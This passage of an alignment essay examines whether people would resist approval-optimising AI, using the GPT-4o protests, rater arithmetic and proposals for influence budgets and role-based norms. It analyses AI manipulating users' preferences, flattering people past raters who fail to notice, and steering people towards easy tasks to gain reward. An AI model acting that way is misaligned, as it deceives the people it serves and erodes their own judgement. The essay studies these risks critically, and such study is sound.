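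If people cared only about living in reality, it wouldn't matter whether they were asked to enter the machine or to leave it. Some of those who refuse to enter seem to be protecting the life they already have. That motive would support Taylor's case before an AI took control, when resisting would keep things as they were, but weaken it afterwards, when resisting would mean giving up a familiar life. These answers are also hypothetical, and Taylor considers such judgements a poor guide to what people want.

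People also give up control willingly. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) points out that societies exist partly because people trade some freedom of choice for security and prosperity. According to the study, people who feel ineffective as decision-makers give up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders in return for economic security. If people respond to AI in the same way, an AI adviser that made them doubt their own judgement would also make them less likely to resist it.

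Wanting to protect an aim may even give a person a reason to hand over control. Suppose the founder expects her aims to be 50% fulfilled if people stay in charge, 60% under an AI that optimises for approval, and 90% under an AI that pursues her real aims. She has a motive to oppose the approval-optimising AI if she can have the one that pursues her real aims. But if the only alternative is for people to stay in charge, she has a motive to support the approval-optimising AI, unless she values control enough to outweigh the extra 10 percentage points. Taylor's conclusion therefore requires comparing the AI with the alternatives. An AI that changes people's aims could do very badly in that comparison, while one that only occasionally misjudges them might not.

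### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of its users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, although by then users needed a subscription to choose it.

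People resisted losing GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on user approval. This looks like the opposite of what Taylor predicted. Many of them valued the model for its warmth, but they weren't defending the flattering update of April 2025, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

The users may have been defending their own aims. Someone who had spent a year writing a novel with GPT-4o, or who found it easier to talk to than anyone else, lost something useful when a company took it away without asking. If so, the protests fit the experiments on decision rights, because people wanted to choose for themselves which model to use. People can also want warmth from a machine without being fooled by it. One PRISM participant accepted that AI has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way".

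Alternatively, a model trained to please people might make them want to keep it, whether or not it helps them. They would then be in Bob's position after his conversion, and their protests against losing it would be a product of the training. This would make it risky to rely on people to resist, because the AI that most needed resisting would also have the most defenders.

A trial could separate these explanations better than a protest, which both predict. Randomly chosen users would go without GPT-4o for a month and then say whether they wanted it back. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a similar study of Facebook, in which people asked to deactivate their accounts before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. If GPT-4o's users felt better without it and no longer missed it, that would suggest their attachment had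 been bad for them. If they still missed its help with their own projects, that would suggest they had been defending their aims. Some users would probably fall into each group.

The protests show that an approval-trained AI can win loyal supporters, but not that those supporters would let it govern them, since people could stop using the product whenever they liked.

### Whether the data would include people's objections

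A defender of learning from judgements can reply that the method already addresses Taylor's worry. If people disapprove of living under an AI that optimises for their approval, that disapproval is also a judgement. A good predictor would learn it and give such a future a low score, so the AI would avoid it.

The reply works for an approval-directed AI if people have considered the question. If the founder would reject a plan to put the AI in charge, the AI doesn't carry it out. The remaining danger is that she approves of something she has misunderstood.

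Bob's objection doesn't stop an approval-maximising AI. The AI counted the objection as the −100 he gave at the first step, and found that his later approval outweighed it. More accurate data about how strongly he objected would only change how many steps it took to make up the loss.

An approval-directed AI can still miss the objection if developers use ordinary ratings to teach it what people approve of. Raters usually judge single answers, and nobody asks them what kind of AI should have power. They may dislike manipulation and still reward it when they don't recognise it. Suppose flattery adds 2 points to an answer's rating, and raters take off 10 points when they notice the answer steering them. If they notice once in ten answers, they take off 1 point on average, so flattery still raises the average rating by 1 point.

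Developers could collect the objection separately by asking people what an AI should never do, as PRISM did, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it. If they averaged it with millions of thumbs-ups, the AI could make up for breaking the rule by pleasing people in other ways. People who felt strongly might also exaggerate, as other strategic raters do. A firm limit avoids the first problem because higher ratings elsewhere can't offset a violation.

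### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limits of this kind. They accept that any AI people use for long will affect what they want, and treat the amount of influence as something to control. Their method compares a person's preferences at each time *t* with what they would have been under a baseline, such as having no AI or having a human tutor. If Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is the distance between the two, the AI must satisfy

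$$\sum_{t} \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

where *B* is a budget for the whole period and δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose a developer could measure the founder's appetite for praise on a scale from 0 to 100. It would stay at 30 without the adviser, but with the adviser it rises to 32, 35 and 39 over three months, leaving gaps of 2, 5 and 9. If δ<sub>max</sub> is 10 and *B* is 15, no single gap is too large, but the total reaches 16 in the third month and exceeds the budget.

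The formula counts a lasting change again at every step, so if the adviser had raised her appetite for praise by two points and then stopped influencing her, the adviser would still break the budget in month eight. A lasting change that she welcomed would count in the same way. The formula also measures the distance between average preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out. For example, an AI that was equally likely to make someone much more trusting or much more suspicious would show no influence.

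A lot depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline for an AI would be wrong for someone with an addiction, who may need a large change. The founder has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Without an adviser she would go on believing that her cash will last, so staying close to that baseline protects her from manipulation but not from her mistake.

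They therefore add four other conditions, which an AI would have to meet together with the limits on influence:

- It shouldn't increase the conflict between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term commitments.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- It shouldn't make factual errors worse where those errors shape what the person wants.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

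Looking back has the same weakness as serving someone's final preferences, because a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. The limits on influence are meant to stop the AI from converting him. The condition on factual errors would rule out praise that made the founder more confident about her cash. It wouldn't require the adviser to correct her, though Kanwal and Tran say an AI may do so when the evidence is reliable.

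They present this as a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, which nobody can observe directly, and where to set the limits. If developers solved those problems, people would have less reason to fear that an AI would change their aims. But they would still have reason to object if it pursued their approval at the expense of the aims they already had.

### Norms for the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would not make anyone's preferences the target. They argue that an AI should meet standards suited to its role, such as tutor or general assistant, and that everyone affected should have a say in those standards. In their view, a good assistant

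- doesn't assume it is certain what someone wants;
- helps with hard choices without making them for the person;
- gives a person's values priority over an immediate request where the two conflict, and lets those values grow without manipulating them;
- respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

The standard for a business reviewer could include warning a client who is about to run out of money. The founder would probably agree to that rule before she read any praise of her plan. Her investors and employees would also have a say, since they lose too if the company fails. She might still give the warning a thumbs-down, but that rating would no longer decide whether the reviewer had done its job.

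Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current training is closer to this than people usually say. Developers often ask raters whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they personally want. The raters' judgements are therefore evidence of how to apply that standard.

Role-based standards don't remove every incentive to manipulate. An assistant that adds up its rewards across many tasks can gain by steering people towards the tasks it finds easiest. If it scores 0.9 for polishing the founder's pitch and 0.5 for repairing her cash flow, it gets more reward when she asks about the pitch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing the AI to try to do each task well but have no preference between different sequences of requests. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

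Agreeing on the standards would also be hard. In the PRISM answers, truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted cited sources or the consensus of experts, while others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human, with 131 asking for one that does and 76 for one that doesn't. They were much more united in opposing influence, so a rule against manipulation might be an easier place to start, though agreeing on what counts as manipulation could also be hard.

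The standards would still come from what people say. If developers train an AI on judgements of whether it met them, it could learn to look compliant, so developers would need checks that don't depend on the impression it makes, such as whether clients found out about a cash shortage in time. But people can agree on a standard in advance, with time to think and advice from others who aren't being flattered. They can also decide how much power a role carries. An AI reviewer that can only comment on business plans has no control over the future for people to resist, even if training has made it too eager to please.
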